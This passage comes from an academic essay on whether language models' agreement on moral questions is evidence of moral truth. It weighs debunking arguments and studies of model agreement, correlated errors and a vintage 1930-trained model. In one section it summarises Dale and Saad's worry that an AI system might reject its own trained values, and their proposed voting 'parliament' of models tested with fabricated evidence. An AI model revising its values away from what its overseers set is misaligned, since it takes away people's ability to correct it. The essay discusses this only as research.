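Line 2 is therefore fairly secure, but line 1 is more disputed. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone told IBM Think that language models only predict the most plausible continuation and don't reason morally. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* takes the opposite view, that the best models give more sophisticated and sensible moral answers than most people would. Even if that is right, the models' skill comes from training, much as a lawyer's comes from law school. But explaining the models' verdicts by their training doesn't debunk them if the explanation includes good reasoning. The debunker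 needs line 1 to mean that training explains the verdicts without such reasoning, and that is much harder to establish.

### Two charges against the models

The weakest part of the argument is line 3. The pretraining loss has no term for geographical truth either, yet models correctly answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Most people who wrote about Australia's capital knew what it was, and a model that predicts their words well picks up some of what they knew. So a process can track the truth without rewarding it, if it copies from people who track it.

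Without line 3, one can still draw two different conclusions, which people often confuse. The *redundancy charge* is that the models' agreement adds no evidence beyond the human opinion the models learned from. Suppose an accurate opinion poll shows that most people condemn bribery. If popular moral opinion is any guide, this is some evidence that bribery is wrong. Polling the same people again would confirm what they think, but it wouldn't give any further reason to think they are right.

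The redundancy charge succeeds only if the models' verdicts depend on human opinion and on nothing else that bears on whether those verdicts are true. It requires no claim about evolution, because it doesn't matter whether people got their opinions from evolution or from careful thought, or whether the opinions are correct. Even if the charge succeeds, models have some use as evidence, since someone who doesn't know what people think about bribery could find out from a model.

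The *off-track charge* is that the models' moral verdicts, like their sources, have no connection with moral truth. This charge needs further support, because if human moral opinion tracks the truth and models reproduce it faithfully, their verdicts indirectly track the truth. So anyone who makes the charge has to show either that human moral opinion is off-track or that the models reproduce it unfaithfully. Evolutionary debunking is an obvious way to argue that human opinion is off-track, but someone who uses it can't go on trusting that opinion while dismissing the models.

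There is some evidence of corrupt copying. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that English-centred training text can skew models towards the values of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies, and that the skew may persist in multilingual models. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* similarly expects the text to reflect dominant cultural and institutional views. *Reasoning or Rhetoric* found that some models justified their choices in the style of mature moral reasoning but made choices typical of a much less mature stage. This fits the paper's idea of moral ventriloquism.

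None of this shows that the copying removes all connection with the truth. A sample skewed towards rich countries is still a sample of human opinion, and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reviews earlier work which found that larger models match people's moral and political values more closely. The skew also matters more for some questions than others. It could greatly affect what models say about duties to elderly parents but hardly affect what they say about torturing people for fun. The off-track charge therefore has to rest mainly on debunking the human sources.

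### Street's dilemma for models

If someone thinks the models' agreement is evidence of moral truth over and above human opinion, we can ask them Street's question about training: is there any relation between training and moral truth?

If training has no relation to moral truth, the models would give true verdicts only by luck, as a drifting boat might happen to reach Bermuda. If there is a relation, the obvious link is through the people who wrote the training text and set the rewards. In that case, the models' verdicts are evidence only because human opinion is, and we already had the human opinion.

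Realists can accept the first answer much more easily for models than for humans. If selection has no relation to moral truth, realists have to doubt nearly all their own values, but if training has no relation to it, they can just stop consulting models about morality.

The second answer is also easier to defend. Street rejects the tracking account of human values, but hardly anyone doubts that models' verdicts come largely from human text and ratings. A realist can say that models condemn slavery because people condemned it in writing, and that people condemned it because they recognised that it was wrong. Street disputes the claim about people. But in making the claim about models, the realist concedes the redundancy charge, since it connects models with moral truth only through human opinion.

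The restated dilemma is therefore a problem for people who want to count the models' moral judgments as additional evidence, because they need a connection between training and moral truth that doesn't depend on human opinion. It doesn't threaten moral realism.

### How training differs from selection

Many of the people whose writing ends up in training text were trying to work out what is right, and some developers try to as well, whereas natural selection involved no such attempt. This weakens the off-track charge if trying makes people more likely to get something right, as it usually does. But astrologers tried for centuries to get their predictions right without success, and Street would say that moral writers were in a similar position, because they could test their moral judgements only against other moral judgements. The redundancy charge is unaffected, because the model is still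 copying people, even if those people were sincere and thoughtful.

On Street's account, selection directly shaped only people's basic tendencies, whereas models train on text that contains finished judgements, often with arguments for them. Models therefore start much closer to a verdict than people who start from a feeling of warmth or disgust. This strengthens the causal premise and the redundancy charge, because fewer influences come between the cause and the verdict.

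Training on human text weakens the off-track charge. People who inherit a tendency to favour their own group may have to reason their way out of it. The text contains expressions of that tendency and centuries of argument against it, so if human reflection has brought people closer to the moral truth, models can copy the result.

Finally, developers choose what to train a model towards. Dale and Saad distinguish several possible targets: what people prefer, whatever a procedure such as a referendum chooses, a specific moral standard such as maximising utility, or whatever values the true moral theory endorses, without developers having to say which theory that is. Natural selection could never target moral truth in this way, so developers' freedom to choose weakens the analogy. However, Dale and Saad find that technical proposals often assume that the target should be human preferences. Social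 scientists have established ways to measure preferences, but many moral notions are hard to measure.

This freedom also deprives models of a defence available to humans. Clarke-Doane suggested that our basic moral beliefs may be safe because we could not easily have had different ones. Developers could easily have chosen different principles for a model, at least on controversial questions, and the model would have given different verdicts. If rival companies choose similar principles, their models may agree for that reason alone.

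### Is upbringing a better comparison?

In all three respects, training is more like an upbringing than natural selection. Parents and teachers hold moral beliefs themselves, pass them on more or less ready-made, and choose what to teach. People also debunk beliefs by pointing to upbringing, for example by telling someone they believe in God only because their family did. In *The Origin of Belief*, DiPaolo and Simpson call criticisms based on a belief's causes "etiological challenges".

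The best-known discussion is the political philosopher G. A. Cohen's lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, which describes identical twins separated at birth, one raised as a Presbyterian and the other as a Roman Catholic. When they meet at twenty, each already knows the other's arguments and how to answer them. Then they realise that if they had grown up in each other's homes, they would almost certainly have held each other's beliefs. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for them to keep their convictions.

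Cohen turns the story into an argument with three premises. The first is that it isn't rational to hold a belief rather than a rival one if you know you lack good reason to. The second is that you lack good reason if you can't justifiably think your grounds are better than those of people who hold the rival belief. The third is that many people can come to see that they hold a belief because of their upbringing, not because they have better grounds than people brought up differently. If all three are true, these people's beliefs are irrational. Cohen is unsure whether the argument is sound, because the premises look hard to fault but we don't ordinarily regard such convictions as irrational.

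A belief isn't undermined just because it depends on upbringing. Someone raised to believe that the earth is round would have thought it flat if raised to think so, but can reasonably reply that the evidence for a round earth is overwhelming. The twins can't reasonably say the same of their religions, and it doesn't help if each knows a deeper case for their own religion than for the other's, since neither has reason to think that the other twin's case is any less deep.

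The problem extends beyond religion and politics to philosophy. In 1961 Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work. At Oxford he came to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which are true by virtue of meaning, and synthetic ones. Most philosophers of his generation who studied at Harvard rejected the distinction, and Cohen thought he probably would have too if he had gone there.

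White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, draws a weaker conclusion from such cases. He notes that the cause of a belief can also be a reason for it. If you believe that Tom's baby is a boy because you remember that the baby is called Owen, your memory both explains the belief and supports it. White doubts that facts about a belief's origins do much by themselves to undermine it. In the Oxford case, Cohen should worry that able philosophers at Harvard disagreed with him, but he should worry just as much if he had acquired his belief in some other way. Boot's reply to the lecture, *Paradoxes of Conviction*, rejects Cohen's argument as fallacious.

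Cohen's and White's views have different implications for a trained model. Cohen says that a hypothetical twin is as much of a challenge as a real one. On this view, agreement among existing models is no defence, because it may only show that nobody has trained one differently. But the challenge holds only if the twin's training text offers equally good grounds for its views. A model trained on text praising cruelty would be more like a person brought up to believe the earth is flat, and its disagreement wouldn't discredit the other models.

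If White is right that debunking arguments get most of their force from actual disagreement, an imaginary dissenting model matters less. We would then ask whether the training was a reliable way to learn about morality, which depends on how much the people behind it knew.

Cohen also points out that upbringing explains the *difference* between the twins' beliefs. They may hold the beliefs they share, such as that God exists, entirely because they drew the right conclusions from their evidence. If models trained on very different texts all gave the same verdict, the differences between the texts could not explain their agreement. Cohen's challenge would then apply only if some other equally good training would have led to a different verdict.

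DiPaolo and Simpson connect challenges to beliefs based on upbringing with indoctrination, which gives a further reason to distinguish the two stages of training. Pretraining is more like a broad, disorderly education in which a pupil meets arguments on many sides. Post-training can be closer to indoctrination if it rewards a verdict regardless of the reasons for it.

Cohen's puzzle is about your own convictions, whereas a person who consults a model is deciding whether to trust someone else's. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, starts from the fact that most of our beliefs come from other people, though we don't always believe what they tell us. Discounting a pupil's testimony is much easier than giving up a conviction of your own. If a pupil repeats a lesson, you have whatever evidence the teacher had, and a whole class repeating it gives you no more.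 Upbringing is therefore a better comparison than evolution for the redundancy charge, but evolution still matters for the off-track charge because it may have misled the teachers.

### Inheriting the developers' mistakes

A model can also inherit its developers' mistakes about debunking arguments. Dale and Saad consider developers who try to give an AI system the correct values, and who therefore have to decide which of their own values survive debunking. They may leave out a sound value because they accept a bad argument, or pass on a bias because they ignore a good one. Even developers who judge all the arguments correctly may find it hard to convey to the system how those arguments should affect its goals.

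In one of Dale and Saad's examples, an engineer's values are correct, but misleading evidence suggests that evolution has debunked all of them. Intuitively, the engineer shouldn't just give those values to the system. So a debunking argument can affect what developers ought to do even if it is unsound.

Training a system to imitate people doesn't solve the problem. If those people respond badly to debunking arguments, the system won't learn to respond well. Developers could look for people who respond well, but experts disagree and often don't say what their views imply in practice. Ratings have a similar weakness, since Dale and Saad think it would be foolhardy to rest a high-stakes decision on how an adult without special training would respond to a debunking argument. A system might also overgeneralize. If it learns to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice stems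 from tribalism, it might reject special concern for friends and family for the same reason.

An AI system could apply a debunking argument to its own training. It would know that humans helped select its values, and that humans often influence one another's values in ways that don't track the truth. Dale and Saad compare this to people who turn against a religious or political upbringing because they decide that their teachers knew no better than they do. Dale and Saad treat this as a safety risk because a safe system might become dangerous once it changed its values. They would therefore rather have systems revise their values too little than too much, provided that people can correct the systems later.

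Their own proposal is a "parliament" of AI systems that think differently and can act only when most or all of them agree. They hope that a debunking argument that misleads one member won't mislead the others. They illustrate the proposal with three copies of GPT-4, tuned to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who holds that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences) and a defender of common-sense morality. The copies receive fabricated evidence that the belief that premature death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected with moral truth. They then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. If the vote must be unanimous, one vote against prevents the killing.

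The redundancy charge is a problem for this example, because three copies of one model share all their pretraining and might make the same mistake for the same reason. Dale and Saad also suggest varying the members' training data and architecture, which would probably make their agreement more informative than agreement among copies of one model tuned to play different roles.

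## Does shared training explain why models agree?

Every moral verdict a model gives depends on its training, but that alone doesn't explain why different models agree. Two pupils at different schools may give the same answer because their schools use the same textbook, or because each worked it out. If models agree because of what their training has in common, they should share mistakes as well as correct answers, and a model trained on very different text should often disagree with the rest. Researchers have tested the prediction about mistakes extensively, but have only begun to test the one about text.

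### How far models agree

In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues tested 28 models on more than a thousand short moral scenarios. In clear cases, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, most models chose the commonsense option. In unclear cases, such as whether to tell a white lie, most showed no clear preference, though closed-source models tended to agree with one another.

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* used a method economists use to infer what people want from how their choices change with prices. It asked 39 models five questions to be answered from 0 to 5, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, or to put a few people at risk to save many. In each of 161 rounds, a model picked from a list of 100 possible sets of five answers. The lists changed each round and usually left out the model's favourite set, so it had to trade one answer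 against another. A model with stable preferences would not contradict in one round a preference it had shown in another. Seven models were more consistent than 95% of simulated random choosers. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have been that consistent.

The study then repeatedly mixed choices from these seven models and sorted them into groups, each of which a single set of preferences could explain. Depending on the pair, two models landed in the same group in 24% to 48% of the mixtures, with an average of 30%. The paper describes this as a shared core with real variation. It suggests shared text as a possible cause of the core, but a habit of answering near the middle also helps explain it. The seven models' estimated ideal answers lay between 2.2 and 3.06, where 2.5 is neutral.

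Machidon found much closer agreement on a set of 500 simpler questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with one another 91% of the time, and each matched the human majority on 88% or 89% of the items. The models' verdicts were only slightly more alike than those of the human annotators, who agreed with one another 88% of the time.

The commercial models were much more alike in their reasons than the humans were. When annotators judged an everyday act to be wrong, they marked which of ten principles it violated, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth or keeping promises. Machidon measured the overlap between two annotators as the number of principles both marked divided by the number at least one marked. The overlap averaged 0.42 for pairs of humans, 0.69 for pairs of the three commercial models, and 0.35 for pairs of one human and one model. The gap between human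 pairs and model pairs was similar for questions about duties and excuses but nearly vanished for questions of justice, where two humans chose the same reason 73% of the time and two commercial models did so 76% of the time.

The models resemble one another much more than they resemble people, which would be odd if they had worked out independently why each act was wrong. A shared vocabulary picked up in training explains it more easily. But the models may instead have followed the instructions more carefully than the annotators and converged on better reasons. Machidon's data can't rule this out, because nobody has a set of correct moral reasons to check the answers against, and five annotators are too few to show how much people in general would overlap.

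Models' moral judgments also vary by developer. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* had 21 models rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, such as an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. US adults had rated the same scenes in an earlier survey. On average, the models were more lenient than the Americans about breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity, and stricter about cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty. OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 formed their own cluster, while those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the human ratings.

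For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings than the smaller ones. This is a problem for the simplest version of the causal premise, that models just reflect human opinion. If that were true, models that predict human text better should match human opinion more closely, and some earlier work did find that larger models match people's values more closely. Perhaps the views in the training text differ from those of the average American, and larger models learn these views better. Or perhaps post-training moves capable models away from the average American's views. In either case, training would explain why the larger models are further from the human ratings, but the models would not simply be copying public opinion.

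### When the wording decides

Some apparent verdicts have little to do with morality. *Geometry of Values* (2026) gave two small Llama models dilemmas in which each option expressed a different value. Their preferences between values were near 50%, and they usually picked whichever option came first. The preferences of GPT-5 mini, a larger commercial model, were steadier, shifting by less than eight percentage points across English, Hindi, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese.

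The smaller of those two models, Llama 3.2-1B, shows the same pattern on factual questions. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that it answered "A" to 81% of a set of multiple-choice questions. It is also one of the seven models that passed the consistency test in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, and it resembled the others least. A model that picks by position from a random list is choosing almost at random, so it may have passed by luck. If it did, the 24% of mixtures in which it matched GPT-4 is roughly what two models with no shared values would score, and the average of 30% is not far above that.

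*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that the same model can also show different moral profiles when it answers a standard questionnaire in different languages. The paper treats these answers as a supplementary check, not as direct evidence of a model's values.

Effects like these can hide agreement as well as create it. Two models that both favour the first option will agree more than their values warrant, while two that react differently to a phrase will agree less. Researchers can detect a preference for position by swapping the options and asking again. If a study asks each question only once, in one order, they can't tell whether models agree because they share values or because they favour the same position.

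### Shared mistakes on questions with known answers

Even a stable verdict on which every model agrees could be a shared insight or a shared error, and we have no answer key for moral questions to check which it is. We do have one for exam questions, so researchers can measure how often models make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second dataset from Stanford, with 71 models and four options per question, the figures were 60% and 33%.

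Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Outsiders often can't tell how much training two models share.

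An invented example shows how much this weakens agreement as evidence. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they make mistakes independently and choose wrong answers at random, an answer they share is right about 98% of the time. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of their joint failures, as in the Stanford data, this drops to 96%. Shared training may also make them fail on the same questions. If both fail on 12% of questions, instead of the 4% expected from independent models, and their wrong answers match at that same 60% rate, an answer they share is right 91% of the time, compared with 80% for a single model's answer.

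However, models can make the same errors without sharing training. Exam questions usually include a tempting wrong answer, and two students who have never met may both choose it. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two accurate models would both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. Using random guessing as the baseline therefore exaggerates how much the models have in common.

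Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a stricter comparison. For each pair of models, they estimate how tempting a wrong answer is from how often the other 36 models in their study agree on it. They also measure how differently the two models write by compressing their answers together with a file-compression program, which shortens the text more when the answers contain the same patterns. On a scale where 0 is the number of shared errors expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different pairs averaged 0.086, which is about half as high but still above chance.

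This comparison has the opposite bias. If every model learned the same misconception from the web, the other 36 models would have it too, and the method would count the misconception as a feature of the question. The contribution of shared training probably lies between what the two studies suggest.

Ali found less in common among models. He gave 24 models 500 exam questions and looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, beyond what differences in general ability would produce. Shared gaps in knowledge should create such groups. But the largest pattern followed the letter of the correct answer, and it depended on Llama 3.2-1B. Ali then rotated the options and counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in every position. A marginal pattern remained, which Ali traced to two pairs of near-duplicate models and possibly to Llama 3.2-1B. This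 doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, since models can choose the same wrong answers without failing on the same groups of questions. The test is also fairly insensitive. In simulations, it detected a second ability half as important as the general one only about a fifth of the time.

Repeating a question to a single model gives even less assurance than asking several. In Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), 53 graduate students asked models difficult science and mathematics questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases on the science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and in 48% of those cases that answer was wrong. A smaller model in the same family was less consistent but about as accurate. In an exploratory check, Ding also found that GPT models and two smaller Claude models made some of the same confident errors more often than their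 separate tendencies would predict. Agreement correlated with correctness throughout the study, but weakly.

These studies support the causal premise indirectly. Models from different companies have enough in common to make the same mistakes about chemistry and law, so they can presumably make the same mistakes about morality, though it is harder to say how often they do. Post-training might make moral errors more alike than factual ones, because companies train their models to avoid the same kinds of controversial answers and have no such reason to make them avoid answers about chemistry.

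The finding about accuracy also supports the debunking argument less than it may seem to. The models that shared the most errors also got the most questions right, and they acquired both their errors and their knowledge through training. Training can therefore be a source of shared errors and still be a good source of knowledge overall.

### What a model knows before post-training

If post-training creates the models' moral verdicts, base models, which have only been pretrained, should not have them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested this on four open base models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. When simply asked for a moral judgement, the smallest Llama did little better than chance. But base models are often bad at answering questions even when they have the relevant knowledge, because they were trained only to continue text.

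The researchers therefore used an algorithm that needs no human verdicts on the test items. It labels a few statements "true" or "false" at random, for instance that it's polite to quit a job without notice. It then adds and revises labels to make the whole set more coherent, favouring those that the model can predict from all the other labels and removing contradictions. For every model, the final labels matched human judgements on at least 81% of a sample of 2,024 items, and did so more often than the answers of the model's post-trained chat version. On a test of everyday morality, the method raised one base model's score from 67% to 96%. It worked less well for judging which of two experiences was more pleasant, where the same model reached only 60%.

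So pretraining is enough to give a model most everyday moral verdicts, and post-training makes it state them readily. This doesn't show that the models reached these verdicts independently of people. The algorithm used no human labels, but the models had already read an enormous amount of human moral opinion, and the score measures how well their verdicts match further human opinion. Some items in this test of everyday morality come from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's behaviour, and the models may have read those discussions in pretraining. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have a latent capacity for moral reasoning, but a good memory for what people approve of would explain most of the same results.

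Evidence from inside the models also points to pretraining. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied the base and post-trained versions of seven open models. They looked for attention heads that affect a model's moral verdicts. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers took two phrases that differ in a morally important word, replaced a head's output on one phrase with its output on the other, and checked whether the verdict changed. They repeated the test with phrases about prudence, manners, taste and evidence.

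The attention heads that mattered for moral verdicts mattered about as much for the other kinds of judgement. When a prompt contained the word "morally", they accounted for the same share of the effect in moral and other judgements. Without that word, their share was about a tenth smaller for moral phrases. On 400 scenarios from a standard ethics test, removing these heads reduced the difference between the model's reactions to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for heads chosen at random. The pattern appeared in both base and post-trained versions. The internal features that seemed to detect moral content responded mostly to the word "morally" itself.

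This resembles Dale's view that humans evolved a general capacity for norms and not a specifically moral sense. It also complicates the off-track charge. The heads that help produce the verdict that stealing is wrong also help produce the verdict that a conclusion is unjustified, and hardly anyone thinks that models' judgements about evidence are unconnected to the truth. But the same machinery could apply good standards in one area and bad ones in another. The models do distinguish between the standards. When they were asked what kind of matter a phrase raised, in 81% to 92% of cases they gave the most weight to the answer that human annotators had chosen.

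Post-training can still change a model's values considerably. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared base and post-trained models on a map of values that also shows people's answers to the World Values Survey. On that map's scale, post-training shifted two Llama 2 models by less than 0.2 and the later Llama 3.1-8B by about 6. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* suggests how such a shift could make rival models agree. Loyalty often requires being less than honest, and developers train their models directly for honesty. If most companies do this, their models will judge disloyalty leniently, regardless of the views in their training text.

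Most likely, pretraining explains why models agree that it is wrong to mock a crying child, and post-training explains more of their agreement on controversial questions. This remains a conjecture about the leading commercial models, because their makers don't publish the base versions.

### A model that stops in 1930

None of this shows how a model's answers would differ if it had been trained on different text. Cohen imagined identical twins raised in different religions, and researchers can now build something close to that. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a vintage model, one trained only on text from before a chosen date. The model, talkie-1930, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The researchers also trained a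 "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on text from the web. According to the developers' page for the twin, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, it exists to allow controlled comparisons between old and modern models.

Levine and colleagues point out that nearly all current models learned from the web, either directly or by training on the output of other models that had. Agreement among them may therefore reflect that one dataset more than human language and culture in general. A model that learned nothing from the web is a much better test.

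Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) collected moral verdicts from talkie for *Time Machine Experiments*, a study of whether talking to such a model would correct people's belief that morality has declined over the past century. They prepared twelve unfinished sentences on subjects such as contraception, abortion, the death penalty, sex before marriage, same-sex relations and women in high political office, and had talkie and GPT-5.5 complete each one with a verdict and a reason. Talkie's completions described both smacking a child who misbehaves and executing murderers as "justifiable". They described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful", because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". The two models gave opposite verdicts on ten of the twelve subjects.

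One would expect this if the text explains the verdicts, but the number is weak evidence of how often the models would disagree in general, because Yakura and colleagues chose morally contested subjects. For one of their two sources, they looked for survey questions on which public opinion had changed most. The models would probably have agreed far more on a list that included theft, murder and broken promises.

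The comparison also rests on a single completion per model for each subject. The researchers sampled each sentence 25 times, generated one more completion without random variation, and selected one that was coherent, gave a real reason and, where possible, took the side the model took most often. On euthanasia and smacking, the model's completions were divided, so a single answer overstates how settled its view was. GPT-5.5 declined to take a side in 94 of 300 initial attempts, so the researchers made it choose between two sides. The contrast may therefore be partly between a model that readily gives a verdict and one whose post-training discourages it.

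Talkie is also an unreliable record of what people thought in 1930. Its verdict matched the majority in old Gallup polls on only five of eight subjects, and even the earliest of those polls was taken after its training text ends. That text over-represents people who could write and publish. Wording caused problems here too, because talkie treated the phrase "for a woman to end a pregnancy" as meaning giving birth until the researchers added "deliberately".

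Some later text also got into the training data, and the model can give a few details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The developers also used modern AI in post-training. They first tuned talkie on examples drawn from old reference books, including etiquette manuals. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers, and trained it further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. It isn't clear how far this affected the twelve verdicts, because *Time Machine Experiments* describes the talkie it used as instruction-tuned in one appendix and as having no instruction tuning in another.

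Leaked text and modern judges would both tend to make talkie's views more modern, so they are unlikely to explain why it disagreed with GPT-5.5. They could more easily explain a verdict on which the two agree. The difference in capability could explain disagreement, because GPT-5.5 is far more capable and a weak model may give an odd verdict when it misunderstands the sentence. Even the twin, which used as much computation as talkie, does better on standard tests. Levine and colleagues suspect that this is partly because software misread many of the scanned pages talkie was trained on. In their experiments, models trained on such scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

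Comparing talkie with its twin would remove most of these difficulties, and Yakura and colleagues recommend such a matched comparison. Nobody appears to have published one for moral verdicts. The best version would use the base models, so that no modern judge is involved, and would include both uncontroversial and contested questions. It would report how often each model takes each side rather than one selected answer.

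If the twins disagreed about interracial marriage, the text would almost certainly be the reason, since little else differs between them. That would establish the causal premise for this verdict about as firmly as an experiment can. Agreement about murder would be harder to interpret, because both bodies of text, though a century apart, repeatedly condemn it, and each twin could have copied the verdict from its own sources. The most interesting result would be a verdict that both twins reach even though one was trained mostly on text supporting the opposite, since copying would not explain it. In other experiments, researchers look for such cases more directly by asking models to reason from first principles.

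### Why dependence on the text is not enough

Debunkers of human morality have no equivalent of talkie's twin, so they have to rely on imagined creatures such as Darwin's hive bees to show that people would have held different values if selection had worked differently. Natural experiments like the kibbutzim help only a little, because children raised there have the same evolutionary history as everyone else. A global debunking argument depends on what a species as reflective as ours would have believed after a quite different history, which we cannot observe. The causal premise is therefore better supported for models than for humans.

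A model's moral views depend on its training text, but this doesn't establish the debunker's conclusion by itself, because a model's views on physics depend on that text in the same way. In 1930, many physicists thought that the nucleus of an atom contained protons and electrons. A model trained only on text from that period would presumably give that answer, while the same model trained on modern text would answer protons and neutrons. The difference would come entirely from the training text, but the text changed because James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932.

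A realist can say that the text on interracial marriage also changed because of a discovery, and a debunker will answer that opinion changed the way fashions do. The answer depends on why people changed their minds. An experiment on models can't settle this, because both sides expect the twins to disagree and current models to agree with one another.

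## If model agreement is debunked, is human moral convergence debunked too?

People disagree about why opinion on interracial marriage changed, but hardly anyone disputes why current models approve of it: they learned from people who do. That seems to cancel whatever evidence the models' agreement provided. Human agreement has shared causes too, though. All humans inherited dispositions from the same distant ancestors, and societies have borrowed ideas from one another for thousands of years. According to the parity argument, anyone who dismisses the models' agreement has to dismiss human agreement as well:

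1. Agreement is no evidence of moral truth if it comes from a shared cause that is indifferent to moral truth.
2. Models agree because of shared training, which is indifferent to moral truth.
3. Humans agree because of shared evolution and culture, which are also indifferent to moral truth.
4. So if the agreement of models is no evidence, neither is the agreement of humans.

Line 1 conflates the redundancy charge with the off-track charge. Ten newspapers that all took a story from one news agency aren't ten independent reports, but their shared source gives you no new reason to distrust the story unless you learn that the agency invented it.

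### The chain from moral truth to models

If moral truth reaches models at all, it presumably does so mostly through a chain like this:

moral truth → evolved dispositions → human opinion → models

Culture shapes how evolved dispositions become moral opinions, and debunkers deny that moral truth influenced those dispositions. At each step, we can ask whether later agreement adds evidence beyond what the source provides, and whether the source itself tracks the truth.

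An invented example shows how different these questions are. You have no idea whether some act is wrong, so you start at 50%. Human consensus on such questions is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct. Each model repeats the consensus with probability 0.95 and otherwise gives the opposite answer, independently of the other models. You don't know what the consensus is, but you ask one model and it condemns the act. A model can be right by repeating a correct consensus or by miscopying a mistaken one, so the probability that this verdict is right is

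0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

The probability that ten models all condemn the act is about 0.479 if the act is wrong (0.8 × 0.95¹⁰, plus a negligible amount) and about 0.120 if it isn't. The ratio is 4 to 1, so if they all condemn it, your confidence that it is wrong should be 80%. No number of models could take it higher, because their agreement can at most reveal the human consensus. If just two models both condemn the act, your confidence should already be 79.8%. If you knew the consensus beforehand, you would be at 80% without consulting any model.

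Someone who treated the ten models as independent witnesses would multiply the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.35, for each verdict, and by about 177,000 for all ten. That person would be more than 99.99% sure, with no better evidence than yours. The example also favours the models by assuming that they miscopy independently. Real models share many of their mistakes, which would pull the figure for ten back towards the figure for one.

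If the human consensus is instead right only half the time, a verdict leaves you 50% confident that it is right, whether it comes from one model, ten agreeing models, or the consensus itself. The models copy the consensus as accurately as before, but the consensus is no evidence of which answer is right.

The parity argument therefore fails against someone who makes only the redundancy charge. Refusing to count ten models as ten separate witnesses lowers an inflated figure to the 80% that human opinion already supported. But the argument succeeds against someone who says the models are off-track because evolution misled the people they learned from. That objection lowers the figure for human opinion itself from 80% to 50%, so it undermines human moral beliefs as well as the models' agreement.

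If the models copy the consensus badly, that makes only their own verdicts less reliable. If they repeated it just half the time, their verdicts would be worthless, but people could still be 80% confident in their own opinion.

Nobody knows the real figure for human opinion. The whole dispute about evolutionary debunking could be described as being about whether that figure is above 50%. The figure may well differ between questions about cruelty and questions about inheritance.

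### Are humans independent witnesses?

The redundancy charge also applies to agreement among humans. Suppose that an evolved disposition points towards the right answer with probability 0.7, and that each of 60 societies independently follows it with probability 0.9. You should then be 66% confident in one society's verdict and 70% confident in a unanimous verdict from all 60. If you treated the societies as independent witnesses, you would be practically certain. So agreement among people who share evolved dispositions is weaker evidence than their number suggests, and someone who argues "everybody thinks so, so it must be true" makes the same mistake as someone who counts each model as independent evidence.

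Human moral belief is still in a different position from the models' agreement, because most people don't base their moral beliefs on how many others share them. You may think it wrong to torment an animal because of what it does to the animal. If you learn that your neighbours agree with you only because they share your dispositions, you lose some confirmation, but you keep your original reason. Kahane would ask whether that reason rests on an intuition with an off-track origin. That is a fair question, but it concerns whether the disposition is reliable, which doesn't depend on how many people share it.

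The example also makes societies look more like copies than they are. People argue with their traditions, and some may reason their way to conclusions that their dispositions would not have suggested. If such reasoning can reach the truth independently of those dispositions, human agreement is stronger evidence than the example suggests. The same would be true of agreement among models that could reason this way.

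### Seven morals in 60 societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched ethnographers' descriptions of particular societies for evidence of how much humans agree about morality. They were testing their theory of morality-as-cooperation, which holds that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of living together. They used game theory, the mathematical study of how people's choices affect one another, to derive seven kinds of behaviour that they predicted every society would regard as good: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting property.

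The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources, covering 60 societies in six regions, from hunter-gatherer bands to modern states. They recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Of the 962 cases they found, 961 presented the behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in the Pacific, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a show of dominance. Seven other paragraphs described respect for property in Chuuk as good.

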